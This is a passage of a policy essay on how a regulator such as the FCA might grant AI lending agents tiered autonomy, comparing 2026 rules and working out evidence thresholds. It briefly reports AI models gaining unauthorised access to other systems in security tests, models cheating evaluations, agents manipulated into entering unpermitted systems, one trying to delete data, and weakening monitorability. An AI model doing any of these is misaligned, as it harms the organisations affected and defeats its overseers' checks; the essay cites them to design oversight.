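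However, somebody has to search the right logs. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan missed a set containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across that set in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no others as severe. It had kept the evidence all along, but it noticed the gap in its search partly because it was preparing to show that evidence to an outsider.

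The lender should also keep its logs where the agent can't change anything. Rein points out that logs are useful against a misbehaving agent only if the agent can't interfere with them.

Retesting can be misleading or impossible. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, where a model can appear to complete a difficult task by exploiting how the test works. This could happen by accident at the relief desk. If the lender reran last month's cases on a new version that could see current account records, the agent could find out what had happened to each borrower and look much more accurate than it was. And if the supplier had withdrawn the version that refused a borrower in March, the lender couldn't retest it when she complained in the autumn.

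Monitoring may also get harder. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) names financial services among the high-stakes settings for agents and says the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected.

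A lender can still produce good evidence about common mistakes. People can judge from the file whether the agent should have granted a borrower relief, and a lender with complete logs and regular retests could probably show more about its wrongful refusals than one that relied on employees. Rare failures are harder to rule out. To be 95% confident that a failure happens in fewer than one case in 10,000, the FCA would need about 30,000 cases without one, all from the current version of the agent. A small lender might not have that many in a year. For rare failures, the FCA would do better to restrict what the agent can do, for example by blocking it from reporting missed payments to credit agencies, than to rely on evidence that it won't fail.

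## What current AI rules give latitude for

Regulators wrote a lot of guidance on AI agents in 2026, but hardly any of it rewards a firm for being well run. Most of it calls for stricter controls when an agent could do more harm or acts with less human review. A few schemes relax the rules after a system has performed well under supervision. The most ambitious attempt to give latitude for governance itself covered medical software and ended in 2022.

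### Latitude for governance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the riskier kinds of medical software one product at a time. In 2017 it began a pilot called Pre-Cert, short for precertification, to find out whether it could judge the company instead. More than 100 companies asked to take part, and the FDA chose nine, including Apple, Samsung, Roche and Tidepool, a small non-profit. Its working plan had four steps:

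1. The FDA would appraise the company's record and habits in patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility and cybersecurity, and whether it had a "proactive culture".
2. A company that passed would get one of two levels of certification. The higher level required a record of producing safe medical software.
3. The company could then release lower-risk software without prior review and riskier software after a shorter review. How much it could skip depended on both its level and the product's risk.
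4. It would share data on how the software performed in use, and the FDA could reconsider its certification if the results were poor.

Like the workable version of the proposal, this plan took account of both hazard and governance. (Pre-Cert was for companies that make software, though, not for the hospitals that use it.)

In September 2022 the FDA reported that the approach it had piloted wasn't practical under existing law. American law ties the agency's decisions to evidence about each device, so the FDA had no general power to let a product skip review because it trusted the manufacturer. Three senators, including Elizabeth Warren, had questioned its authority as early as 2018. The law also limited how many products the FDA could include in the pilot. The pilot is therefore weak evidence on whether well-run companies make safer software, but better evidence that a regulator may need new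 legislation before it can reward good governance.

Three months later Congress gave the FDA a narrower power. A manufacturer can now submit a plan for future changes along with its device. The plan describes each change, how the manufacturer will test it and what result the new version must achieve. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FCA could do something similar for the lender's agent by agreeing in advance that a new model version may go live once it has matched outside reviewers on, say, 3,000 past cases. That would help keep evidence from going out of date whenever a supplier updates a model. But this latitude covers only one product and only changes the regulator has already considered, so a manufacturer can't get more of it by having a good reputation.

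#### Legal defences in Colorado and Texas

Some American states have tried to reward good governance by offering firms a defence in court. Under Colorado's 2024 AI act, a firm accused of algorithmic discrimination would have had a defence if it had found and corrected the violation through its own testing, internal review or user feedback, and had also followed a recognised framework, such as NIST's or ISO/IEC 42001. Colorado postponed the act, then repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, as LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) reports. The act never took effect, so no firm used the defence.

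Colorado's replacement AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026), it shifts attention from the technology to its outcomes. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, lists three duties for banks. They must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show a customer all the data the AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and give people a way to correct mistakes. These duties apply to well-run and careless banks alike. This helps a borrower in trouble, because she can look for the mistake herself instead of relying on the bank's controls to catch it.

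Colorado may still give firms some informal latitude. When the state's Department of Law revised its draft rules in October, it promised in the cover letter that the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms came into compliance. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise isn't binding and doesn't define those violations. The Chamber wants at least 12 months before the duties apply or, failing that, a formal right to notice and a chance to fix violations. It represents the firms that would benefit, but its complaint about vagueness is fair, because a firm can't work towards leniency without knowing what would earn it.

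The timetable is also uncertain. Jordan Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement is suspended after Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the earlier act. The department still went ahead with a 26 October hearing on its rules and kept the January date in its draft.

Texas has a defence in force. Its Responsible AI Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits a short list of uses, such as deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and he must first give a firm 60 days to put things right. A firm also escapes liability if it discovered the violation in one of several ways:

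- someone told the firm about it;
- the firm found it by testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave;
- the firm found it by following guidelines from a state agency;
- the firm found it through an internal review, and it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

The framework therefore matters only for the last of these, and a firm that follows no framework but tests its system can use the same defence. The act also targets intentional misconduct, so a lender whose agent refused sick borrowers by mistake probably wouldn't need the defence.

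The defence also isn't worth much in most years. The maximum penalty for a single violation that a firm can't cure is $200,000. If a lender has a 1-in-50 chance each year of facing one such penalty, a defence certain to succeed would be worth $4,000 a year. That wouldn't pay for much monitoring, although the defence would be worth more if the attorney general could prove many violations at once.

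Still, a legal defence has one advantage over a certificate, because the opponent in a dispute has good reason to expose a policy that existed only on paper. But nobody examines the firm's governance until that dispute, which comes after the harm. In Texas the borrower also can't bring the case herself, so her protection depends on whether the attorney general pursues it.

#### Auditors and fines

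California has begun to regulate the people who would check a firm's governance. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. One sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI. The other requires a state agency to set up a registry of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a firm needs to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned that a separate Californian regime would fragment the rules.

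An early version of the first bill, from 2025, would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits if an approved body had certified them. Registering auditors is a modest safeguard, whatever reward a legislature attaches to an audit. Gujarat also certified its pollution auditors, but they falsified readings until the researchers changed who chose and paid them.

The EU's AI Act gives firms credit for governance when authorities set fines. Among other things, authorities must consider the technical and organisational measures the firm had in place, whether it reported the violation itself and what it did to limit the harm. The better a firm's controls, the smaller the fine it can expect. The Act doesn't specify how large the reduction should be, so a lender would find it hard to estimate the saving when planning its budget.

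### Latitude for measured performance

Utah has a scheme in which an AI system earns autonomy in stages. Since 2024, a state office has been able to agree to relax rules for a company testing AI. The company must show that it has the expertise and money to run the test responsibly, and an effective plan to monitor and reduce the risks. The test must also be limited in size and length.

Under one such agreement, the company Doctronic began using AI in January 2026 to renew prescriptions for patients with long-term conditions. The agreement covers about 190 common drugs but excludes injections and controlled substances, such as strong painkillers. For each class of drug, doctors review the first 250 renewals before the patient can collect the medicine. After that, the AI can renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor approving each one. In Mills's terms, the doctor moves from approver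 to observer, one class of drug at a time. The state can end the agreement, and Doctronic had to obtain malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

The review of 250 renewals can detect a system that is often wrong, but it could miss rarer mistakes. If the doctors find no mistakes, the state can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.2% of renewals in that class are wrong. If the AI then handled 50,000 renewals a year, it could still make almost 600 mistakes. The list of excluded drugs limits how much damage each of these could do. The company's main evidence before the launch was that its AI had agreed with doctors on treatment in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. That is weaker evidence for renewals, because deciding how to treat a new complaint is a different task from noticing that an old prescription has become dangerous.

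Utah's scheme also combines governance with performance. A company's plan for monitoring risks helps it get into the scheme, but doesn't decide how much the AI can do alone. The FCA could follow the same sequence with the lender, requiring decent controls before it tries the agent at all, then requiring employees to approve the first few hundred refusals of each kind, starting with simple requests for a one-month pause.

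California's rules for driverless cars have three main steps. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues a permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for general use. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the state's utilities commission. Companies must report collisions to the DMV, and those testing cars have had to report how often the driver or the software ended autonomous driving. A company can easily improve this last figure without making its cars safer, for example by testing on quiet roads.

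In 2025 the DMV proposed requiring at least 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. A fixed minimum is harder to manipulate than a company's own judgement that it is ready, but it can't show that a car rarely kills anyone. Roughly 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, or about 0.0006 per 50,000 miles, so a car could be many times more dangerous than a human driver and still complete the test without a death. The DMV has to judge from minor collisions and near misses, and hope that these predict fatal crashes reasonably well.

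The DMV can suspend a permit immediately if a car poses an unreasonable risk, as it did with Cruise. Its 2025 proposal would also let it limit the size of a company's fleet, or where, how fast or in what weather its cars may drive. These restrictions would give the DMV the middle levels of an enforcement pyramid. But Cruise had also withheld information about the crash, which shows that a performance-based scheme depends on governance at least to the extent that firms must report their performance honestly.

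### Latitude for low hazard and limited autonomy

Most of the new guidance for finance bases controls on what an AI agent does and how much it does alone. A firm gets latitude by using AI for something fairly harmless or by keeping a person involved. It loses that latitude when it changes the agent, for instance by letting the agent write to accounts, even if the firm has done nothing wrong.

| | What decides how strict the controls are | Who decides first | Who can check | Legal force |
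|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA | Existing duties, applied in light of the agent's autonomy and risks | The firm | FCA supervisors | The duties are binding |
| EU AI Act | The purpose of the system | The provider | National authorities | Binding, with duties for high-risk uses phased in later |
| US examiners' framework | Consequences of failure, transfer of agency and human oversight | The bank | Bank examiners | None of its own |
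| Singapore | Possible harm, autonomy and access to data and tools | The firm | Nobody in particular | Voluntary |
| Financial Stability Board | Risk, complexity and autonomy | The firm | National regulators, if they choose | Voluntary |

#### Britain

The Mills Review makes the fullest case for basing expectations on autonomy. Mills argues that as a system does more by itself, the main questions change from accuracy to harder ones about consent, accountability and redress. One of his seven main recommendations is that the FCA monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt its regulation accordingly. But he doesn't recommend regulation specific to AI, as the law firm Freshfields (2026) points out. He thinks the existing framework is sound, and the firms he consulted mostly wanted to know how to interpret it.

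Mills also wants the FCA to use AI in its supervision to detect patterns across firms that no single firm could notice. This would be useful if, for example, ten lenders' agents began refusing the same kind of borrower after a model update. It could also make hazard-based regulation less dependent on a firm's own description of its agent.

In November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a web page for firms, technology providers and social media platforms, which it plans to update regularly. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA worries most about agents that go beyond giving information to moving money, arranging borrowing or making investments at speed and scale. A regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplied the agent. The firm must show that it understands how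 autonomous the agent is, what risks it creates and what controls it needs, both in real time and under stress.

These are much the same things a lender would have to show to earn latitude. But in Albu's account the FCA expects them of every firm that uses agents, so a lender that shows them meets its obligations without earning lighter ones. A supervisor might count good control of AI towards the lighter supervision that the FCA's general strategy promises, but a lender couldn't rely on that when deciding how much to spend on monitoring.

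The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) also collects examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and testing programmes. Such examples help an honest lender that doesn't know what its regulator wants, but a careless lender can copy them into its policy.

#### The EU

Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the right training and authority, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer finds a serious risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell people when AI is used in decisions that affect them, and some of them can ask for an explanation. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments have since backed a delay to December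 2027 for uses such as credit scoring.

A system that only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment can avoid the high-risk category, unless it profiles individuals. A chatbot that points borrowers to a form would therefore not be high-risk. An agent that assesses a borrower's finances to decide on payment relief probably would be, if that decision counts as judging creditworthiness, which is debatable. Whether an employee approves the agent's decisions or only observes them makes little difference to the category. The Act's requirements therefore scale with a system's hazard, but only loosely with its autonomy.

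The EU AI Act makes one concession based on a deployer's governance. A bank that complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial law counts as having met the Act's duty to monitor a high-risk system. Every bank has to follow those rules anyway, so the concession saves banks from doing the same work twice but gives nothing extra to a bank that governs itself unusually well.

#### The United States

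In April 2026 the three US federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. The new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three agencies, explained that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies said they would ask for information about how banks use them.

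The exclusion gives banks less latitude than it might seem to, even though it covers every bank's agents, however badly the bank manages them. The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, and the agencies said they wouldn't criticise a bank for departing from it, according to Quartz (2026). Other laws, such as those against discrimination in lending, apply to a bank's decisions whatever software it uses. But the exclusion left banks without a description of good practice for agents, which makes it harder for examiners to tell a well-governed agent from a neglected one.

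On 4 November the OCC (2026) filled part of this gap with a framework for its examiners. (The OCC calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent presidential order, and acknowledges using AI to help prepare the document.) The framework's main principle is that a bank's controls could tighten as the consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow, with less weight given to how sophisticated the technology is. A simple rule-following agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. At the relief desk, a crude script that reports missed payments to credit agencies would need more attention than a capable model that suggests wording for letters.

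Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further factors, including whether a decision is reversible, how sensitive the data is and what permissions the agent has. It stresses that the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable requirements for banks. Examiners can use the framework to decide where to look, which may be its main value. But the framework is a weak basis for latitude, because a bank that faces no definite requirement has little to gain from an exemption.

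#### Singapore, Hong Kong and the Financial Stability Board

Singapore published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to assess and limit an agent's risks before using it, make specific people accountable, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life and help users act responsibly. It also recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs, and requiring human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. Organisations get no legal relief for following the framework, though they might use it to reassure customers.

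Hong Kong's monetary authority has also issued a paper, which Lai covered in November. She expects smaller banks to have difficulty, so good governance there is probably a condition for using agents rather than a way to earn lighter treatment.

In October the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, published 12 practices for firms that adopt AI. The June draft (FSB, 2026) called them a "menu", and the final version is also voluntary. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that human oversight should depend on the risk, complexity and autonomy of each use. One FSB case study shows why, describing tests at a large life insurer in which people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

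The final version is stricter about agents than the draft. Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The lender might require approval whenever a borrower mentions illness, when a refusal would lead to a report to a credit agency, or when the agent's reading of her income differs from last month's by more than a fifth. Such triggers are cheaper than having people review everything. But an agent that overlooks a mention of illness won't ask for approval, so the lender would also need a separate check for such words or a review of a random sample of cases that set off no trigger.

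The FSB also dropped its earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees", and now warns that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This matters for the sixth premise, that the case for latitude holds for AI agents. If an agent were much like a new employee, a lender with a good record of managing people could reasonably expect to manage agents well. But the FSB evidently no longer thinks the comparison is safe enough to recommend.

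According to DIGIT, smaller institutions may need fewer safeguards than larger ones. That makes sense for financial stability, since the failure of a small lender seldom threatens other firms. It makes less sense for protecting borrowers, because a wrongful refusal does the same harm whatever the lender's size.

### Temporary waivers

Regulatory sandboxes let a firm try a product under supervision, usually with some relief from the ordinary rules. They differ a good deal in how much relief they offer:

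| | What the firm gets | What it has to show | How it can lose the relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU sandboxes | Guidance, and no fines under the AI Act for honest mistakes | A plan agreed with the authority | By departing from the plan, ignoring guidance or creating a risk that it can't reduce |
| UK AI Growth Lab (proposed) | Temporary changes to rules that obstruct an AI product | That the product is promising and the safeguards adequate | By breaking the conditions of the trial |
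| US SANDBOX Act (a bill) | Waivers of federal rules for two years, renewable up to a total of ten | The benefits, the risks and a plan to reduce them | By failing to meet the waiver's terms |
| Texas sandbox | Up to 36 months without some state licences or rules | The benefits, the risks and a plan to reduce them | By creating an undue risk or breaking laws that still apply |

The EU's sandbox scheme is the most cautious. Participants stay liable for any harm they cause others, so a borrower harmed during a trial could still claim compensation. The AI Act required every member state to have a sandbox by August 2026, though lawmakers have moved to delay that deadline as well.

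When the UK government proposed its AI Growth Lab in October 2025, it suggested that some protections, including those for consumers, safety and workers, should not be relaxed. This would protect the borrower, but it might leave the lender with few useful changes to request, since most of the rules that get in the way of a relief agent exist to protect consumers. The government also hoped to make successful changes permanent. Every firm would then benefit, including badly run ones that had never taken part.

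Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. Companies would apply for waivers from federal rules through a White House office, which would pass each request to the agency responsible for the rule. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the White House office. That might prevent an overcautious agency from blocking useful products, but it would also let officials who don't supervise the company overrule the agency that does.

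A regulatory sandbox mainly rewards novelty. To get in, a firm needs a new product and a rule that blocks it, so a lender with excellent controls and an AI agent that is already legal has nothing to apply for. Governance affects admission, because most schemes ask for a plan to manage the risks, but a firm with an outstanding plan doesn't get a longer waiver than one with an adequate plan.

Sandboxes are more useful as a source of evidence. The lender could let its agent refuse relief without human approval for six months while outsiders re-decided a sample of the cases. This would give the FCA evidence about agents that policy documents can't provide. But the lender would know it was being observed and would probably put its best staff on the trial, so the FCA would have to check again once the agent was in ordinary use.

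### How many are proportionate to governance?

Strictly speaking, the EU's rule on setting fines is the only rule now in force that gives more latitude for better governance. It lets an authority reduce the penalty after a violation. Texas also gives credit for governance, but its defence is all or nothing, and a firm can often use it without following any framework. Pre-Cert would have been a third example, with two levels of trust and a benefit before anything went wrong, but the FDA lacked the power to run it.

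None of these laws lets a well-governed deployer run an agent with less human review than a competitor using the same agent for the same purpose. Where regulators have allowed an AI system to run with less review, as in Utah and California, they have relied mainly on how the system performed.

There are practical reasons for this. A regulator can often judge hazard from a description of what the agent does, and can measure performance by having someone check the agent's decisions. To judge governance, it has to assess the whole firm and defend that assessment if a disappointed applicant challenges it. Legislators may also find it hard to explain to a borrower why her lender can refuse her without human review when another lender can't.

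Regulators have had little time to try such rules on agents, so their absence isn't evidence that they would fail, but it does mean that nobody can point to a working example. In December 2026, a British lender that wanted its agent to refuse relief on its own would have to persuade the FCA that the agent was safe for that purpose under existing duties. A good record of governance would help it make the case, but no AI rule specifies how much weight that record carries.

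## How much evidence each tier should require

The FCA could give a lender's record a definite weight by publishing a set of tiers, with the evidence an agent needs to enter each tier and the events that would return it to a lower one. The table shows one possible version for the relief agent, but a regulator would have to choose its own numbers.

| Tier | What the agent may do without approval | Evidence for entry | Checks that continue | What moves it down |
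|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing. A person approves every action. | A list of risks, a responsible manager, an off switch, and enough staff to do the work without the agent | Outsiders plant mistakes in the approval queue | Staff miss more than a fifth of them (the lender then stops using the agent) |
| 2 | Grant a one-month pause with interest frozen, or waive a late fee | 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of its proposed grants are wrong | Outsiders re-decide a sample of grants every month | More mistakes than a 2% rate could plausibly produce |
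| 3 | Also refuse simple requests, after a seven-day delay | 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its proposed refusals are wrong | Staff re-decide one refusal in ten before the delay ends | More mistakes than a 1% rate could plausibly produce |
| 4 | Also refuse requests that mention illness, without delay | The same for 0.5% of all refusals, and for 1% of those that mention illness | Outsiders re-decide one refusal in ten afterwards | Seven or more mistakes per 500 checked |

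At every tier, a person has to approve reports to credit agencies, and hiding a fault or an update suspends the agent.

A lender qualifies for tier 1 by showing good governance. Each later step depends on how well the agent has made decisions, as in Utah's staged review of prescription renewals. The agent may grant relief on its own at an earlier stage than it may refuse it, since a pause granted by mistake, with interest frozen, mostly costs the lender. Checks continue at every tier because, in Harrington's model, a trusted firm that nobody inspects has no reason to comply.

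The tiers limit what the agent can do as well as who approves it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure and finds every kind at both autonomy levels it compares. Autonomy affected how far a failure spread and whether anyone could undo it. So requiring approval doesn't make tier 1 safe, and limits on how far a failure can spread and on actions that can't be undone matter most in the higher tiers.

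### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent is wrong with probability p each time it acts. The chance that n checked actions are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a clean record would be very surprising, so the FCA can rule out that value of p with 95% confidence. The highest failure rate it can't rule out is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

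The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Drug regulators use the same "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

| Clean checks | Highest failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

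The limits of 2%, 1% and 0.5% in the tiers therefore require 149, 299 and 598 clean checks.

In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) criticise the common rule of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals, though they admit that their own company's tool for controlling agents uses this rule by default. After ten approvals with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the agent's failure rate is 25.9%, so the record can't rule out an agent that fails a quarter of the time. The chance that the next action will fail is lower, at 1 in 12, if every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand.

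A low rate of harmful actions can still mean many harmed borrowers. Suppose a large lender's agent takes 100,000 actions a month, and reviewers check 5,000 at random and find nothing wrong. They still can't rule out a rate as high as 0.06%, or about 60 harmful actions a month.

A test that allows no mistakes will often fail good agents. An agent that is wrong only 0.2% of the time would fail such a test of 299 refusals 45% of the time. The FCA could instead check 628 refusals and allow up to two mistakes. This would give the same confidence that an agent meets the 1% limit, and the agent that is wrong 0.2% of the time would pass 87% of the time.

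The lender also mustn't be able to retake a test until it passes by luck. An agent that is wrong 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing either test, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual guarantee no longer holds if testers choose the sample size or the pass mark after seeing results. The FCA should fix both beforehand and limit the number of attempts.

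Demotion has the opposite problem, because even a good agent will sometimes have a bad month. If outsiders checked 500 refusals a month at tier 4, an agent that is wrong 0.5% of the time would average 2.5 mistakes a month. It would reach seven in a month about once in six years, whereas an agent that is wrong 2% of the time would do so in 87% of months. If a single mistake were enough for demotion, the good agent would qualify for demotion in nine months out of ten.

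### When the assumptions fail

These calculations assume that reviewers notice every mistake, that mistakes are independent, that the sample resembles the agent's real work and that the agent doesn't change.

If reviewers catch only 80% of mistakes, 250 clean checks count as only 200, and the highest possible rate rises from 1.2% to 1.5%. If they catch 35%, as in the earlier example of planted mistakes, it rises to 3.4%. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding when to authorise an AI system, gives credit for human review only if someone has measured it with planted mistakes at a realistic workload. For serious harms, the lender's own measurement isn't enough.

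Mistakes also tend to cluster. Suppose the FCA makes its 250 checks over 25 days, ten a day, and the main danger is a faulty data feed that spoils a whole day's decisions. The FCA then has 25 independent observations instead of 250, and it can't rule out that the feed fails on 11% of days. It would learn more by checking one decision a day for 250 days.

A random sample may contain too few of the cases that matter most. If one borrower in 20 mentions an illness, 250 checks would include about 12 such cases. Even if the agent decided all 12 correctly, it could still be wrong in as many as 22% of all cases where a borrower mentions an illness. Tier 4 therefore has a separate requirement for these borrowers, and meeting it would take about 300 checks of their cases with no errors.

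Taneja and Weber describe a subtler problem with evidence from the lower tiers. If an employee rejects the agent's bad proposals, a clean record of completed actions partly reflects her judgment, and promoting the agent would remove her review. The FCA should count the agent's original proposals, including any she changed. Even then, borrowers may behave differently once the agent works alone, for example if they learn which phrases get them a pause.

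Someone who wants to abuse the agent can also keep trying. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues built a model of tests for whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task with several steps. In one example, the agent failed ten times at each of four steps. Under their assumptions, this record puts the agent's chance of completing the task below 1% over 169 attempts if every failure sends it back to the start, but over only 10 attempts if it keeps its progress. Likewise, a fraudster trying to talk the relief agent into cancelling a debt might do better if the agent remembers what he has already persuaded it to accept.

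### After an update

After a full reset, the agent returns to tier 1 and its old record no longer counts. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 is similarly strict. According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, it accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They think this wastes useful evidence because small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability, though they acknowledge that fixes sometimes introduce new faults. With a full reset every eight weeks, the lender might never leave the lowest tiers and would have a reason to put off security fixes.

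A partial reset should keep more of the old record the surer the FCA is that the new version is no worse. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) models this for self-driving cars. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old version's safe miles count in full. If the assessor has some doubt, they can count for much less, and in one case the new version needs more testing than the old one did.

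Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply a similar method to a car that moves from winter to summer driving. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The car's software stays the same, so the result doesn't show how much credit to give an updated model.

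Rerunning past cases can reduce the doubt. If the new version makes the same decision in 2,940 of 3,000 cases that outsiders have already re-decided, people need to review only the other 60. But this test can't show how borrowers will respond to the new version's questions, so the agent might drop one tier until reviewers find no problems in a fresh sample of conversations.

Srivastava proposes a reset that depends on the size of the change. The lender would record beforehand which evidence depends on which component. If a piece of evidence depended critically on the model, a small patch would require someone to review that evidence, a minor update would require a new test, and a major one would make the evidence invalid. Evidence that didn't depend on the model would survive. (The proposal is untested, and it doesn't cover many small patches that add up to a big change.)

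This would be a sensible way to reward good governance, because a lender that can show exactly what changed would get a partial reset instead of having to start again.

### Harms that no record can rule out

Some harms are too rare to test for. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than average American drivers. Strigini (2021) equates this to 12.5 years of non-stop driving for 100 cars. To show with the same confidence that no more than one loan refusal in a million leads a borrower to harm himself, a lender would need about three million refusals without such a case.

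Other harms are too hard to undo. Taneja and Weber exclude 13 of their 33 classes of action, including destructive commands and access to passwords, from promotion no matter how good the agent's record is. For the relief agent, reports to credit agencies should also be excluded.

The lender can still gather useful evidence about these harms by testing the controls. Srivastava splits the expected loss from a failure into the chance of the failure, the chance that it gets past the controls and the severity of the harm. Suppose 300 clean checks show that the agent tries to send a wrongful report in fewer than 1% of cases. Testers then force 3,000 such attempts, and the software block stops them all, which shows that it fails less than 0.1% of the time. Together, these results put the rate of wrongful reports below 1 in 100,000. Showing this by checking the agent alone would have taken about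 300,000 cases. (Each result has 95% confidence, so the combination has at least 90%.) The forced attempts have to resemble real ones, and the block has to work outside the model, where the agent can't override it.

A cap on losses limits the damage from mistakes that nobody finds. If 60 harmful actions a month go unnoticed, but none can cost a borrower more than £40 before a person looks at her account, the total is at most £2,400 a month. The lender could set that much aside for compensation. Delays also help by making actions easier to reverse. Safin and Balta propose write staging, in which an agent first makes a pending entry. The seven-day delay at tier 3 is a version of this.

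Staged exposure means starting with few borrowers and adding more as the record grows. Bishop and colleagues estimate the chance of getting through the next period without a mishap, rather than trying to prove a tiny failure rate. Their method starts from more cautious assumptions, but the simple assumption behind the 1-in-12 figure illustrates the approach. Under that assumption, after n clean actions, the chance that the next m are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 900 clean actions, the chance of another 100 is 90%. If the FCA accepted a one-in-ten chance of a mishap at each stage, the lender could increase its total number of actions by about a ninth each time. But a small pilot only limits how many people a fault can reach, so even in a pilot, Srivastava wants a tested control against any serious harm that the evidence hasn't ruled out.

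### Safety cases

Thresholds cover only what someone thought to measure. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and operators keep them up to date for as long as the system exists.

The lender's main claim might be that borrowers are at least as safe with the agent at tier 3 as they were with the relief team. It would support this with narrower claims: the agent makes few wrongful refusals, employees catch planted mistakes, the block on credit reports works, and staff can take over. An inspector could then look for gaps and might notice, for example, that the argument doesn't cover borrowers who give up before making a formal request.

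A safety case can also combine evidence about governance with evidence about results. According to Bishop and colleagues (2022), Western aviation regulators accept evidence that the developer followed good practice, without requiring statistical proof that the software meets their target of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both evidence of good development and independent checks, including statistical tests. The nuclear approach suits AI agents better, since a lender can produce evidence of good practices it doesn't follow.

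Safety cases have two weaknesses here. Traditional ones rely on stable designs and known ways of failing, which AI agents lack (*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, 2026). The argument in a safety case may also be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) give the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*. Strigini (2025) shows that even a small doubt about the argument can greatly raise the estimated risk. If an argument puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 10 million per mission, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and the real figure is 1 in 100, the overall chance is about 1 in 1,000.

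The FCA could use a safety case to decide what its tiers should cover but promote agents only when they meet thresholds it set in advance, because a persuasive writer can make a weak argument look better more easily than a bad sample.

### Would such thresholds stall useful agents?

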